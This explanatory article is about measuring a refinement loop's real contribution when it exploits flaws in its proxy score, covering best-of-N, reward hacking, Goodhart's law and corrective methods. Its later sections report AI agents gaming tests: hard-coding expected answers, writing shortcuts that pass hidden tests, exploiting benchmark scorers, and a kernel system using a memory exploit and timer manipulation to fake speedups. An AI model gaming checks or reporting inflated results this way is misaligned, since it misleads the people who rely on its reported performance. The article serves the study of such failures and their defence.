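# Measuring a refinement loop's contribution when part of its gain is exploitation

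## Refinement loops, single passes and the comparison between them

A refinement loop is a procedure that an AI system runs while it answers a question, repeatedly changing its candidate answer, or choosing among several, to raise a score. A chess program runs one when it searches possible continuations before moving. A chatbot runs one when it drafts sixteen replies and returns the one that a second neural network rates highest. Researchers classify such procedures as "inference-time" or "test-time" computation because they do extra computation on each question after training has ended.

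We can measure what a refinement loop adds by comparing its answer with the one the same system gives without the loop. The loop's own score is the most convenient measure for this comparison, but it is risky to rely on. The score is usually learned from data and has errors, so a loop that optimizes it will find some answers that are better and others whose scores are too high. Measuring the real contribution requires a second measure of quality that the loop did not optimize, and a clear definition of "without the loop".

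### Forward passes and four kinds of loop

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. The numbers that govern the arithmetic, called weights, come from training and stay fixed afterwards. A forward pass is one trip through the stack, from input to output. Here, a single pass means the answer the system gives without the refinement loop, using one forward pass or, for a language model, one generation without revision.

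A refinement loop is a procedure wrapped around the network. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, treat most such procedures as variations on one scheme, in which a generator proposes answers, a verifier scores them, and the loop shifts the output toward high-scoring answers. The variations differ in what the loop changes and where the score comes from.

The most literal kind of refinement loop adjusts the answer itself by gradient descent. The network takes the question and a starting guess, often random noise, and returns a single number called the energy, which is low when the guess fits the question. Each step changes the guess slightly in the direction that lowers the energy fastest, leaving the network's weights unchanged. Dai and Du cite a system called IREM that solves harder algorithmic problems than those in its training data by running more of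 these steps.

Best-of-N selection chooses among answers without revising them. As *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it, a language model draws N independent answers to a prompt, a reward model (a function that scores answers for human preference or for correctness) rates each, and the procedure returns the top one. A larger N raises the expected reward but requires more generation. It may not raise quality, because more draws also make it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Dai and Du give the exact effect for rewards without ties. Selection multiplies an answer's probability by N·F^(N−1), where F is the fraction of the model's answers that earn a lower reward. With ten draws, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about nine times as likely as in a single draw, and a median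 answer becomes about one-fiftieth as likely. The formula depends only on how answers rank by reward, so an answer with an undeserved high rating gets the same boost as one that deserves that rating.

Tree search builds a tree of possible futures. AlphaZero, the board-game program from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), chooses a move by simulating a series of games from the current position, each following a path down the tree. Its network supplies a policy (a probability for each move) and a value (a predicted outcome), which steer later simulations toward promising branches. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same idea applied to text, with reasoning steps in place of moves and either a learned value function or the language model's own assessment in place of the network's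 value.

The fourth kind is repeated revision. A language model receives a question and a draft, obtains feedback on the draft, and writes a new one. Yang and colleagues sort these methods by whether the feedback comes from the same model, a separate critic model, or an external tool such as a test suite, a debugger or a formal proof checker. The feedback is often written criticism without a number, so there is no score to compare until someone chooses one, such as the share of visible tests that a program passes. Feedback from the same model is also limited by the model's ability to judge its own reasoning, and prompts that invite criticism can lead it to change answers that were right.

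### Repetition without a score

Some networks run the same layers many times without optimizing any observable quantity. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) lists several, including universal transformers and small recursive reasoning networks, and distinguishes them from designs in which inference works by optimizing a learned energy. A purely recurrent network passes an internal state through the same block repeatedly and produces no score showing whether the state has improved.

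In *Energy-guided Recursive Model*, Zhao and Tang (2026) ran a recurrent puzzle solver 128 times on each of 1,000 mazes, repeating its block 64 times per run, and then selected one answer per maze. Only the selection is a refinement loop in the sense used here. A single run solved 89.1% of the mazes. Selecting by a learned halting score raised this to 97.3%, and selecting by an energy built from the puzzle's rules raised it to 99.3%, which was every maze that any of the 128 runs had solved. More repetitions of the block did not reliably help, since with only 16 per run the pool contained a correct answer for 99.9% of the mazes, compared with 99.3% at 64.

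Some theoretical work makes refinement loops and single passes somewhat harder to tell apart. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) shows that ordinary transformer layers with shared weights can be read as energy-based updates. Dehmamy et al. (2026), in *NRGPT*, built a language model whose processing provably becomes gradient descent under certain conditions, though those conditions don't necessarily give the best-performing models. Counting everything that can be read this way as a loop would include a great many forward passes. A more usable test is whether the procedure scores candidate answers as it runs, so that the score can be recorded before and after refinement.

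### Naive and corrected contributions

Let $y_S$ be the single-pass answer and $y_L$ the loop's answer to the same question. Three quantities describe each answer $y$:

- The proxy, $P(y)$, is the score that the loop optimizes. For an energy, where lower is better, flip the sign.
- Quality, $Q(y)$, is what the proxy is meant to track. In practice one estimates it with a measure that the loop did not optimize.
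- Proxy bias, $B(y) = P(y) - Q(y)$, is the amount by which the proxy overrates the answer, with both on a common scale.

The naive contribution of the loop is its gain on the proxy, and the corrected contribution is its gain in quality:

$$\Delta P = P(y_L) - P(y_S), \qquad \Delta Q = Q(y_L) - Q(y_S) = \Delta P - \Delta B,$$

where $\Delta B = B(y_L) - B(y_S)$ is the change in proxy bias.

Suppose a coding system revises a program to pass more of a visible test suite, and a larger hidden suite stands in for quality. The first draft passes 60% of the visible tests and 55% of the hidden ones. The final version passes 90% and 65%. The naive contribution is 30 points and the corrected contribution is 10. The other 20 points come from proxy bias rising from 5 to 25, perhaps because the revisions special-cased the visible inputs. Exploitation means raising the proxy through its systematic errors,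 without a matching rise in quality.

The common scale matters only for $B$, and the corrected contribution needs only $Q$. Percentages of tests passed can be subtracted from each other, but an energy has no natural unit, so "energy minus accuracy" is meaningless until someone calibrates one against the other.

A loop's actual contribution can also be negative when the naive estimate is positive. *BayesPO* (2026) describes a loop that refines prompts for a language model, using an energy that measures how badly each prompt does on a few examples. The energy fell in every case shown. On the Membership task, accuracy on the full test set also fell, from 81% to 49%, because the optimized prompt had gained a length constraint that probably suited the six examples used for optimization and little else.

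### Energy-Based Transformers

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, built a language model in which every word comes out of a loop. An ordinary transformer, the standard architecture for language models, reads some text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An Energy-Based Transformer (EBT) reads the text together with a guess at those probabilities, and outputs an energy. The first guess, $g_0$, is random noise, and step $k$ turns the guess $g_{k-1}$ into a better one by the rule

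$$g_k = g_{k-1} - \alpha \, \nabla_g E(x, g_{k-1}),$$

where $x$ is the preceding text, $E$ the energy that the network computes, $\nabla_g E$ the direction in which a change to the guess raises that energy fastest, and $\alpha$ the step size. During training, the researchers ran two or three such steps, compared the result with the true next token, and adjusted the weights so that the steps would land closer to it. At test time there are two ways to spend more computation on a token: take more steps, or start from several random guesses and keep the one that ends with the lowest energy.

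Gladstone and colleagues' main result is that this extra computation improved perplexity by up to 29% on datasets unlike the training text. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens that come next. The loop has no access to those tokens at test time, so the 29% is a gain in $Q$, not just a drop in energy. Perplexity doesn't measure accuracy on a task, but the researchers chose it partly because the models were too small to score well on many of the benchmarks. The 2025 abstract of *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* gives the figure as 29% more than a standard transformer, while the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version says "up to 29%". The two agree because the standard transformer does a fixed amount of work per token and gained nothing.

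Gains can come from refining a guess or from choosing among guesses, and the split depends a good deal on training. On a benchmark of bracket-matching strings, extra steps alone improved perplexity by 7.19%, and extra steps plus selection improved it by 18.7%. A variant trained without random noise in its steps gained 17.2% from extra steps alone and 17.0% with selection added.

Selection did almost nothing on familiar text. Zhao and Tang took a fixed EBT and 33,000 documents from RedPajama-V2, the collection of web text used to train it, and generated eight candidate predictions for each token. Keeping the lowest-energy candidate cut perplexity from 44.189 to 44.180, or 0.020%. Averaging all eight, regardless of energy, did slightly better at 44.147. This is compatible with the results of Gladstone and colleagues, whose gains grew as the data moved further from the training text, but it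 means 29% should not be quoted as the general value of the loop. Gladstone and colleagues also saw a hint of exploitation. In models with less training, choosing among ten candidates occasionally gave worse perplexity than choosing between two, probably because the larger set included a poor prediction with a low energy. The problem shrank with more training data.

An EBT has no loop-free baseline because one forward pass only gives the energy of a guess, and producing a prediction takes at least one gradient step. Gladstone and colleagues therefore define the gain relative to the minimum number of forward passes that gives a valid prediction. Their "single pass" is a very short loop, run by a network already trained with the loop.

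### What people want from the comparison

One reason to compare a loop with a single pass is to decide whether the extra computation is worthwhile. Each EBT step requires a forward pass plus a gradient calculation, and Gladstone and colleagues accept that a single pass of an ordinary model is often enough for quick responses. Revision loops can even make the result worse. In *Green Code or Costly Code?* (2026), language models rewrote their own programs over five rounds to reduce the electricity the programs use when they run. The final program used less electricity than the model's first version in only 20 of 44 combinations of model and settings, and more in the other 24. These figures exclude the electricity used for rewriting.

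The other reason is to find out which part of a system is responsible for its performance, which also comes up in debates about how far people can oversee a system by watching its loop. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that AlphaZero played considerably worse when it replayed its games with the search switched off, choosing moves from the policy network alone. The networks made the search strong but hadn't learned enough to play optimally without it.

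For this second purpose, the size of the gain depends on what remains after the search is removed. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a chess tournament that included three versions each of AlphaZero and a similar program, Leela Chess Zero. Elo ratings are calculated from game results, so they measure quality of play rather than the value estimate that the search optimizes.

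| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With search (400 simulations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds 693 points to AlphaZero when the baseline is the policy network and 478 when it is the value network. For Leela, the figures are 566 and 440. Both baselines are valid, but the value network is a slightly odd "single pass" because it rates positions and does not name moves. To play from it, one usually rates the position after each legal move (about thirty on average) and picks the best, which is already a search one move deep. Ruoss and colleagues do this with their own value network.

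### Where a single pass ends

The same difficulty is greater with language models, because they generate even a single answer in many steps. In each forward pass, the model produces one token and adds it to the text that the next pass will use. An answer of several hundred words takes several hundred passes, and later passes can build on or contradict the earlier text. Yang and colleagues describe training methods that teach a model to detect and fix its own mistakes as it generates, with no outside feedback at test time. Such a model may do much of its revising within what an evaluator records as one unrevised answer.

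So a comparison has to state where the single pass ends and the loop begins. For an EBT, the loop runs inside each token, and the single pass is a minimal prediction of one token. For best-of-N and repeated revision, the loop runs over whole answers, and the single pass is one complete generation, including any reasoning the model writes before its conclusion. Leaving that reasoning out of the baseline would credit the loop with gains that come from the single generation. A generation is also a random draw, so a fair single-pass figure averages over many questions or many draws. For best-of-N, the first of the N answers is a good baseline because it already exists and is chosen without the reward model.

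## How exploitation inflates the measured gain

The naive contribution is wrong by exactly $\Delta B$, the change in proxy bias between the single pass and the loop. This follows from the definitions alone, so it holds regardless of how the loop works or where the proxy's errors come from. It also holds for averages over many questions, which is the version Wahi (2026) uses in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Wahi calls the average proxy score minus average quality the "signed proxy gap" and tracks its change from the baseline to separate the errors that optimization amplified from those the proxy was already making.

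### Constant, growing and shrinking bias

If a reward model rates every answer 10 points too high, the loop's answer and the single-pass answer both get the extra 10 points, so the bias cancels and the naive contribution is correct. The bias can even vary a lot from answer to answer, as long as its average is the same for the loop's answers and the single-pass answers. So we learn fairly little from a proxy's accuracy on ordinary outputs. We need its accuracy on the answers the loop ends up with, which may be rare in ordinary use.

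Wahi illustrates this with a system that can give only five answers. The proxy is nearly right about the three common ones. It badly overrates the two rare ones, including an answer with a quality of 0.10 and a proxy score of 1.00 that turns up once in 200 draws. A single draw has an average quality of 0.3085. Wahi's probabilities give these results for best-of-N selection:

| Candidates (N) | Naive contribution | Change in proxy bias | Corrected contribution |
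|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.476 | 0.105 | 0.371 |
| 64 | 0.633 | 0.587 | 0.046 |
| 4,096 | 0.700 | 0.908 | −0.208 |

With eight candidates, most of the gain is real. From 87 candidates on, the loop does worse than a single draw, though its proxy score is still rising.

The naive figure can also be too small. Suppose a chatbot's first draft is long and confident, and the reward model gives it 80 when it deserves 50. Training against that reward model could easily produce such a draft. A revision loop then fixes the factual errors and cuts the padding, and the reward model gives the new version 84 when it deserves 70. The naive contribution is 4 points, but the corrected contribution is 20 because the bias fell from 30 to 14. This is most likely when the single pass already exploits a flaw almost fully, so further gains on the proxy have to come from another source.

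### What needs a common scale

The size of the naive contribution depends on the proxy's unit. Doubling every proxy score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so best-of-N returns the same answers. But the naive contribution doubles, and the change in bias grows by the same amount. The proxy's zero point matters less, because an offset cancels just as a constant bias does.

Reward model scores need calibration before anyone can subtract quality from them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each reward model so that unoptimized answers averaged zero. They scaled the reference score to a variance of one and rescaled each proxy so that its implied preferences fitted the reference model's as closely as possible on a validation set.

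Without a common scale, we can still measure the corrected contribution and compare directions. A proxy that rises while quality falls is a sign of over-optimization in any units, and Wahi uses this as a working test. For best-of-N we can go further. Let $q(u)$ be the average quality of answers at reward percentile $u$, with $u$ running from 0 to 1. By Dai and Du's selection formula, the expected quality of the winner is

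$$\int_0^1 q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

This needs the proxy only for sorting. Without a common scale, we can't say what fraction of the proxy's gain was real.

### Best of 16 with a noisy score

Let the proxy be quality plus an error, $P = Q + E$, where $Q$ and $E$ are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A system draws 16 candidates and returns the one with the highest $P$. The single pass is the first candidate, for which $P$, $Q$ and $E$ all average zero.

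The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages about 1.766. Since $P$ has a variance of 2, the winner's proxy score averages $1.766 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.50$. Quality and error have the same distribution and are weighted equally in the sum, so on average each accounts for half of any given total. Quality therefore rises by about 1.25, and the other 1.25 is a change in proxy bias.

When the variances differ, the real share of the gain is $\mathrm{Var}(Q)/(\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E))$, a result that Gao and colleagues prove for normal errors. Keeping the variance of quality at 1 and changing the error gives:

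| Variance of error | Rise in proxy | Rise in quality | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 80% |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 20% |
| 9 | 5.58 | 0.56 | 10% |

As the proxy gets noisier, the naive contribution grows and the real one shrinks. A team that chose the reward model whose own score rose most under best-of-16 would therefore pick the worst one.

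Drawing more candidates doesn't change the share of the proxy's gain that reflects real quality. With 1,000 candidates, the proxy rises by about 4.58 and quality by half as much, 2.29. Independent normal error can account for half of the proxy's gain or nearly all of it, but it can't make quality fall.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality rose and then fell as best-of-N optimized a proxy reward model. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment, and the proxies were smaller models trained on its preferences. Gold reward followed the curve $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, which peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has shifted the distribution of answers. The researchers chose the formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it also fitted a later run with $N$ up to 60,000. They attribute the drop mainly to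 proxies failing on answers unlike those in their training data.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain in quality also depends on the amount of training data. It grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, further optimization does not increase the achievable gain, and doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variance in their experiments. They conclude that reward optimization behaves much like picking among normal random draws with noisy feedback, which supports treating the best-of-16 example as more than a toy example.

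The KL divergence $K$ also limits how much proxy bias can change. Wahi shows that if all of a proxy's errors lie within a range of width $W$, the average bias can change by at most $W\sqrt{K/2}$. This bound is about $0.31W$ for best-of-2. For best-of-16 it is $0.96W$, which adds little because the average bias can never change by more than $W$.

### The optimizer's curse and systematic flaws

In the best-of-16 example, the error averages zero over all candidates but 1.25 over winners, only because the highest score is chosen. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If people choose the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate will be too high on average, even when every individual estimate is unbiased. Their simplest case, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are all worth zero,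 each with an estimation error of standard deviation 1. The winning estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment, the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate, is also 0.85. In a 2007 correction, they revised some of the other figures but confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart.

This is selection inflation, and the arithmetic is the same whether $E$ is measurement noise or a fixed flaw in the proxy. Noise varies between scorings of the same answer, as when a language model judge gives an essay different marks each time. A fixed flaw gives an answer the same undeserved points every time, as when a reward model overrates length.

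Scoring the winner again distinguishes noise from a fixed flaw. If $E$ is noise, the second score has a new error that averages zero, so the winner's average score drops from 2.50 to its true quality of 1.25. If $E$ is a fixed flaw, the second score averages 2.50 again. Rescoring therefore removes the inflation caused by selecting on noise, but removing the gain from exploiting systematic flaws requires a measure that doesn't share those flaws.

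*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives an example of both. The study drew 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics questions and used deliberately damaged verifiers to choose among them. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time. The chosen answer was right 21.1% of the time with a random verifier, whose verdicts were each flipped with probability 50%, and 21.3% of the time with a verifier that checked only the answer's format. The random verifier accepts about half of all single answers and almost always accepts at least one of 32, so its naive contribution is around 50 points, while the real gain is 0.2 points. Running it again on the chosen answers would reveal the problem because acceptance would fall back to about half, but the format checker would accept the same answers again.

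Noise also inflates the measured gain of loops that repeatedly test and keep changes. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the overstatement for the best of $K$ candidates as $(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$, where $h^2$ is the share of the measured variance that is real, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured effects and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normals. With the numbers from the best-of-16 example, this again comes to 1.25.

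A rule that accepts only apparent improvements can make harmful revisions look like gains. Suppose a revision truly lowers quality by 1 point and the measurement noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Among the revisions that pass, the noise averages 1.53, so the average measured gain is about half a point.

These effects are large enough to matter for ordinary test sizes. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimated the apparent gain when an optimizer tries nine prompts on 100 questions and keeps the best. Even if none were better than the original, the top-scoring one would typically appear 2.6 points better, and at least 4.6 points better in one case out of twenty.

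### Heavy-tailed error

When errors are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score still favors quality, because very large errors are so rare. Suppose a candidate in the best-of-16 setup has a proxy score of 10. It could be an answer with a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or an average answer with a quality of 0 and an error of 10. If quality and error are both normal, the even split is about 70 billion times likelier. Now suppose the error's probability density falls with the fourth power of its size, which is much slower than a normal density falls. The average answer with an error of 10 becomes about 17,000 times likelier than the even split. The highest proxy scores then go mostly to ordinary answers with huge errors.

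*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a theorem about this for answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, which is close to what best-of-N selects. The theorem applies when the error is independent of quality and heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, average quality returns to that of unselected answers as the threshold rises. The naive contribution grows without limit, while the corrected contribution goes to zero. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper bound, quality keeps rising instead.

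In these results, heavy-tailed error makes strong selection useless rather than harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the useless case the weak form of Goodhart's law and the harmful case the strong form, and prove that the error's tail determines which one occurs.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy whose error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality, but affects only answers within one standard deviation of average quality. The highest scores then all go to answers in that middle band, so quality stops improving. (The paper gives the limiting quality as 0, but it should be 1, because the strongest selection favors the top of the band.) Without independence, a heavier tail also isn't always worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs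 a case where the error depends on quality and optimizing the proxy drives quality to zero, the lowest possible value in that case, faster when the error's tail is lighter.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, whose scores seem to have light tails. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and found roughly normal distributions, apart from one ambiguous case. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found only modest ones. Since light-tailed independent error can't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues observed, Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are dependent. That reading of the evidence so far seems right to me, but two models are a small sample.

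### When quality rises and then falls

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, ask what happens to quality as $N$ grows, without assuming independence or any particular tail. They work with $q(u)$, the quality of answers at each reward percentile. Their main theorem holds that under best-of-N, average quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The slope of $q(u)$ at the two ends then determines the pattern:

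| Pattern as selection strengthens | Quality among the lowest-scored answers | Quality among the highest-scored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rises with the score | Rises with the score |
| Reward hacking (up, then down) | Rises | Falls |
| "Reward grokking" (down, then up) | Falls | Rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls |

The right-hand column matters most for large $N$, because the selected answer then nearly always comes from the top percentiles. A reward model can rank the bottom 95% of answers perfectly and still lead to reward hacking if its ranking is reversed within the top 5%.

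The theorem is too broad as stated because it covers any bounded measure of quality. Suppose answers in the bottom half by reward are wrong, those from the 50th to the 99th percentile are right, those from there to the 99.99th are wrong, and the remaining 0.01% are right. Best-of-N is then correct 49% of the time with one candidate, 92% with eight, 10% with 1,000 and 99% with 50,000, so its accuracy changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about sign changes to a function that varies with $N$, but that result requires a fixed function. The conclusion holds when $q(u)$ changes direction at most once, which may be a reasonable approximation for many reward models but needs checking.

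The table can also mislead when selection is weak. It describes selection strength starting from near zero, but real loops start at $N = 1$, and quality may peak before that. Wahi's example includes a second proxy that makes its worst error on the most common answer, which is worthless and makes up half of all draws. Quality rises with the proxy score through the lower half of the ranking and then collapses, so the table would predict hacking with an initial improvement. But quality drops at once, from 0.3085 with one candidate to 0.179 with two.

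When quality peaks at some $N$, Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds that $N$ by solving for the point where more selection stops adding quality. The algorithm requires quality scores for a sample of answers, so anyone who can run it can also calculate the corrected contribution. The researchers also tune a softer version of best-of-N, which picks candidates at random but favors those with higher scores. In a synthetic test with 60,000 replies to one prompt, they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of replies. The tuned soft version achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once $N$ reached roughly 50. They also trained small reward models on noisy preference data. With some of these, true reward rose and then fell as selection increased. For proxies that disagreed with true reward throughout, the best setting was no selection.

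### Coverage and a method with a floor

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the turning point through two quantities. The first is coverage, which measures how readily the underlying model produces good answers. If the ideal response is one particular answer that the model gives once in 100 draws, the coverage coefficient $C$ is 100, and a smaller number is better. The other quantity, $\varepsilon$, is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the model's ordinary answers. Up to constants, best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most

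$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and $N$ is large enough relative to $C$. The first term shrinks as more draws make it likelier that the pool contains a good answer. The second grows because more draws also reach rare answers, where the reward model may be badly wrong without much affecting its average error. This is only an upper bound, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall really does grow in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithmic factors.

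Choosing the best $N$ helps but may not be enough. In the worst case, best-of-N with the best $N$ still has a shortfall that scales as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method's shortfall scales as $\varepsilon$, which is smaller when the error is small. This happens because $N$ sets both how many answers the system considers and how strongly selection favors answers the reward model scores highly, since selection can multiply a rare answer's probability by nearly $N$.

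Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates these jobs. It draws $N$ answers and uses their rewards to set a cutoff $\lambda$. An answer below the cutoff gets zero weight, and one above it gets the weight $(\hat r - \lambda)/\beta$, where $\hat r$ is its reward and $\beta$ is a caution setting. The cutoff is the value that makes these weights average 1. The method then samples an answer according to the weights instead of always taking the top one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, no answer can become more than about ten times as likely as it was under the original model, whether the method draws 100 answers or 10,000, so an overrated answer that the model almost never gives stays rare.

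For a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large $N$. Huang and colleagues say the method doesn't degrade with more samples, but they weaken the claim slightly in a footnote. If quality starts above the guaranteed level, it can still fall as $N$ grows, though not below that level.

In the experiments, the pessimistic method's advantage was clearest with poor reward models. On school mathematics problems, best-of-8,192 with the weakest reward model cut the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, about the size of the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%. The pessimistic method had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, though many of the differences were within the margin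 of error. The comparison also somewhat favors the pessimistic method, because the researchers used the best value of $\beta$ for each combination but held $N$ at 8,192.

That weakest model is an OpenAssistant reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, the same family and size as one that Kwa and colleagues found to have roughly normal scores. Light tails evidently didn't prevent its exploitation. As $N$ grew, best-of-N kept raising this reward model's score while accuracy fell, whereas the pessimistic method's score leveled off. Anyone comparing the two methods by proxy score alone would have judged best-of-N the better loop.

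## Scoring both outputs with a measure the loop did not optimize

Correcting the naive contribution takes a second measure, $M$, which we apply to both the loop's answer and the single-pass answer. This measure has errors too. If $M(y) = Q(y) + E_M(y)$, where $E_M$ is its error, the gain it reports is

$$\Delta M = \Delta Q + \Delta E_M.$$

An error that is the same for both outputs cancels in the difference between their scores, as it does for the proxy. The second measure overstates the loop's gain when it overrates the loop's answers more than the single-pass answers. This usually happens because the loop has selected for that measure's errors, either directly or through something correlated with them.

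### What makes a measure independent

A measure is independent only if neither the loop nor the team running it has used it to improve the output. A team that stops its loop when hidden-test accuracy peaks, or tries ten versions and keeps the one with the highest accuracy, has selected on that accuracy and needs fresh tests to measure the result.

A final score can accidentally include tests the loop optimized for. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested a C compiler that the language model Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision to pass the GCC torture suite, a public collection of test programs. The compiler passed 83.3% of 299 held-out tests, but 150 of those tests came from the torture suite, which it already passed in full. On the other 149, its pass rate works out to about 66%.

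Keeping a check secret is not enough, because a model can exploit a check it has never seen. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a computer terminal. Frontier models given only the task description could exploit the scoring program on 323 of them (16%).

The second measure must also not share the proxy's errors. In the best-of-16 example, the winner's quality and its proxy error both average 1.25. Suppose the second measure's error has the same variance as the proxy's error and a correlation of $\rho$ with it. If both errors are normal and independent of quality, the second measure's error on the winner averages $1.25\rho$, so the measured gain is $1.25 + 1.25\rho$. This is correct when $\rho = 0$. When $\rho = 0.5$, the measured gain is 1.88, which still includes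 half of the proxy's overstatement. When $\rho = 1$, it is 2.50, the same as the proxy's. Scoring more questions makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce this bias.

Lastly, the measure should test what the task requires and nothing more. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems. In nine of them, the tests contradicted the problem or accepted only one of several valid outputs. One problem asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for one input the tests accept only (20250126, 1). A correct program will almost certainly fail that test, while one that hard-codes the expected answer will pass. OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded answers on four of these nine problems and on one of the other 145.

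Testing too little causes the opposite error. The C compiler accepted invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice, because the torture suite checks only that valid programs run correctly. NIST, the US standards institute, covers both errors in its guidance, where it asks that scoring functions capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming.

### Which errors each measure may share

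| Measure | Example | Errors it may share with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Checking a proposed route against the maze | Almost none, if the task is stated correctly |
| Physical or end-to-end test | Training a whole model with the new code installed; testing a molecule in a laboratory | Assumptions about which conditions matter in use |
| Held-out tests | Hidden test cases for the same program | Blind spots of the people who wrote both suites |
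| Separately trained scorer | A second reward model | Biases from shared training data, labels or design |
| Human or model judge | Ratings of two essays | A liking for length, confidence or polish, if the proxy learned from similar ratings |

This order suits a typical case but can change with the proxy. Human ratings are a poor check on a reward model trained on them, because the model may have learned the raters' weaknesses. They can be a very good check on a test suite, because a programmer who reads the code will notice hard-coded answers that hundreds of extra tests might miss.

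Physical limits are useful checks because no program can exploit them. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* uses them to check the speed of GPU kernels, small programs that each run an operation on a graphics processor. Multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and an Nvidia H100 can do at most about 990 trillion per second at the relevant precision. If a kernel appears to finish in under 0.138 milliseconds, either it isn't doing the work or the timer is wrong. A kernel can pass this check and still be cheating, since a fake 3× speedup on a slow operation may be well within the limit. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat* describes a defense for live kernel competitions that combines such limits with fixed rules and a language model judge. The defense followed submissions that got past the original verifier by manipulating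 its timer, among other tricks.

Held-out tests are in the middle of the table because they often come from the same source as the visible ones. Gabor and colleagues made theirs by removing a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. In three cases, Anthropic's Claude Code agent wrote a shortcut that passed every visible and hidden test but does not solve the problem in general. The original test cases were badly distributed, and the random sample had the same weakness. Gabor and colleagues found that a language model reading the code was better at spotting such solutions.

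### The AI CUDA Engineer

In a well-known case from kernel optimization, a team reported a proxy score as its result. The Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. The system uses language models to translate operations from PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, into GPU kernels, then runs an evolutionary loop to search for faster versions. Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch.

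Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reproduces a statement in which Sakana AI admitted that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. The company promised a revised paper. Before publication, it had already caught the system reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run and discarded those results, but removing that exploit had not made the score safe to report.

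KernelBench's developers describe how a memory exploit can work. The evaluation program runs the reference code, then the new kernel, and compares their outputs. If the new kernel does nothing, the program may read the reference code's answer, still in memory, as the new kernel's output. The output then appears correct, and the measured time is close to zero.
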